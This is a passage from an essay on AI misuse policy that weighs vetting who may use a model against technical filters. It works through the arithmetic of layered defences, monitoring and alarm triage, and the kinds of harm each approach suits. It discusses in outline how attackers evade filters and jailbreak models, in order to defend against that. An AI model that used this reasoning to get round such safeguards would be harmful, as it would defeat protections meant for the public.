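This objection applies to filters as much as to access rules, so it is no reason to prefer filters, but it does reduce the benefit of a restriction. If vetting prevents 9.5 attacks a year and an equally capable open model appears after six months, vetting prevents fewer than five in total. Once that model is available, the developer should consider lifting the restriction, because it would turn away legitimate users for little benefit. The delay is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use it to repair the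 flaws that the new model finds. A few months would help much less against a biological threat if nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

### Filters and access rules work together

Every access rule needs technical enforcement, so access rules and technical fixes are not the alternatives presented in the five premises. Software has to check identity documents, detect when two accounts belong to the same person, and detect stolen keys, and the rule has no effect if that software fails.

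Filters also work better when accounts are hard to get. Suppose a filter fails once in 100 attempts and the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts. Each account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of getting past the filter, so an attacker who can open accounts freely needs about ten of them on average. If the developer has no filter but accepts only one in 20 false applications, the attacker needs about 20 applications. With both the filter and the application check, the attacker needs about 200. The developer is also much more likely to notice 200 false applications than ten new accounts.

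Vetting also makes alarms easier to investigate. If one user in 1,000 sets off a false alarm each week, a service with 700 million users has 700,000 false alarms a week. A programme with 5,000 vetted members has five, few enough for an employee to telephone each member involved and ask what the work is for. The employee can also compare a request with the member's stated purpose. A question about missile guidance would look odd from a hospital laboratory, even if its wording would pass a filter.

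Anthropic already combines access restrictions with technical fixes. A document on its safeguards describes both classifiers and an arrangement that lets some users reach models the classifiers don't restrict. Requests to Fable are stored for 30 days to help the company detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Customers must accept this monitoring to use the model, so a condition of access supports a technical safeguard.

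Neither access restrictions nor technical fixes can make up for every failure of the other. Malwarebytes reasoned in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) that if Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak, it should fall under the same restrictions as Mythos 5.

### Harms for which the argument works

The argument for restricting access is most convincing for severe harms that require rare and specialised help, such as making viruses more dangerous or writing attacks on newly discovered software flaws. A single success could do enormous damage, relatively few people have a legitimate need for the help, and many of them work for an organisation that can vouch for them. Their requests often don't reveal their purpose. Even here, vetting works best alongside filters, and a programme for trusted users needs much stronger checks than the location rule that failed in Anthropic's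 biology cases.

Restricting access works less well for phishing, propaganda and ordinary fraud. Millions of people have good reasons to write persuasive emails, criminals can use many other models, and each attack usually does too little damage to justify turning away many legitimate users. Email scanners, banks and social networks are better placed to stop these harms. A developer can still require more information from business customers that run thousands of conversations, which might have exposed the dating-app studio sooner.

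Restricting who can use a chatbot adds little when the harm is clear from the content itself, as with sexual images of children. No customer has a legitimate need for a chatbot to make them, so the developer should block them for everyone. An age limit can help when the danger is to the users themselves, but it protects only minors, and only if the age check works.

Restricting access does not work better than technical fixes for errors that reach ordinary users. When a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, vetting them doesn't help because they have no malicious purpose to detect. Suppose a million people ask about a deadline and 5% get a wrong answer. If the developer turns away a tenth of these users at random, it prevents 5,000 wrong answers and withholds 95,000 correct ones, while 45,000 people still receive the wrong date. Restricting access has the same problem with flattery and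 answers that encourage delusions, unless the developer can identify the people most at risk. To make wrong dates less likely, the developer has to improve the model and its sources, or limit what the product does, for example by having it quote the election office's page.
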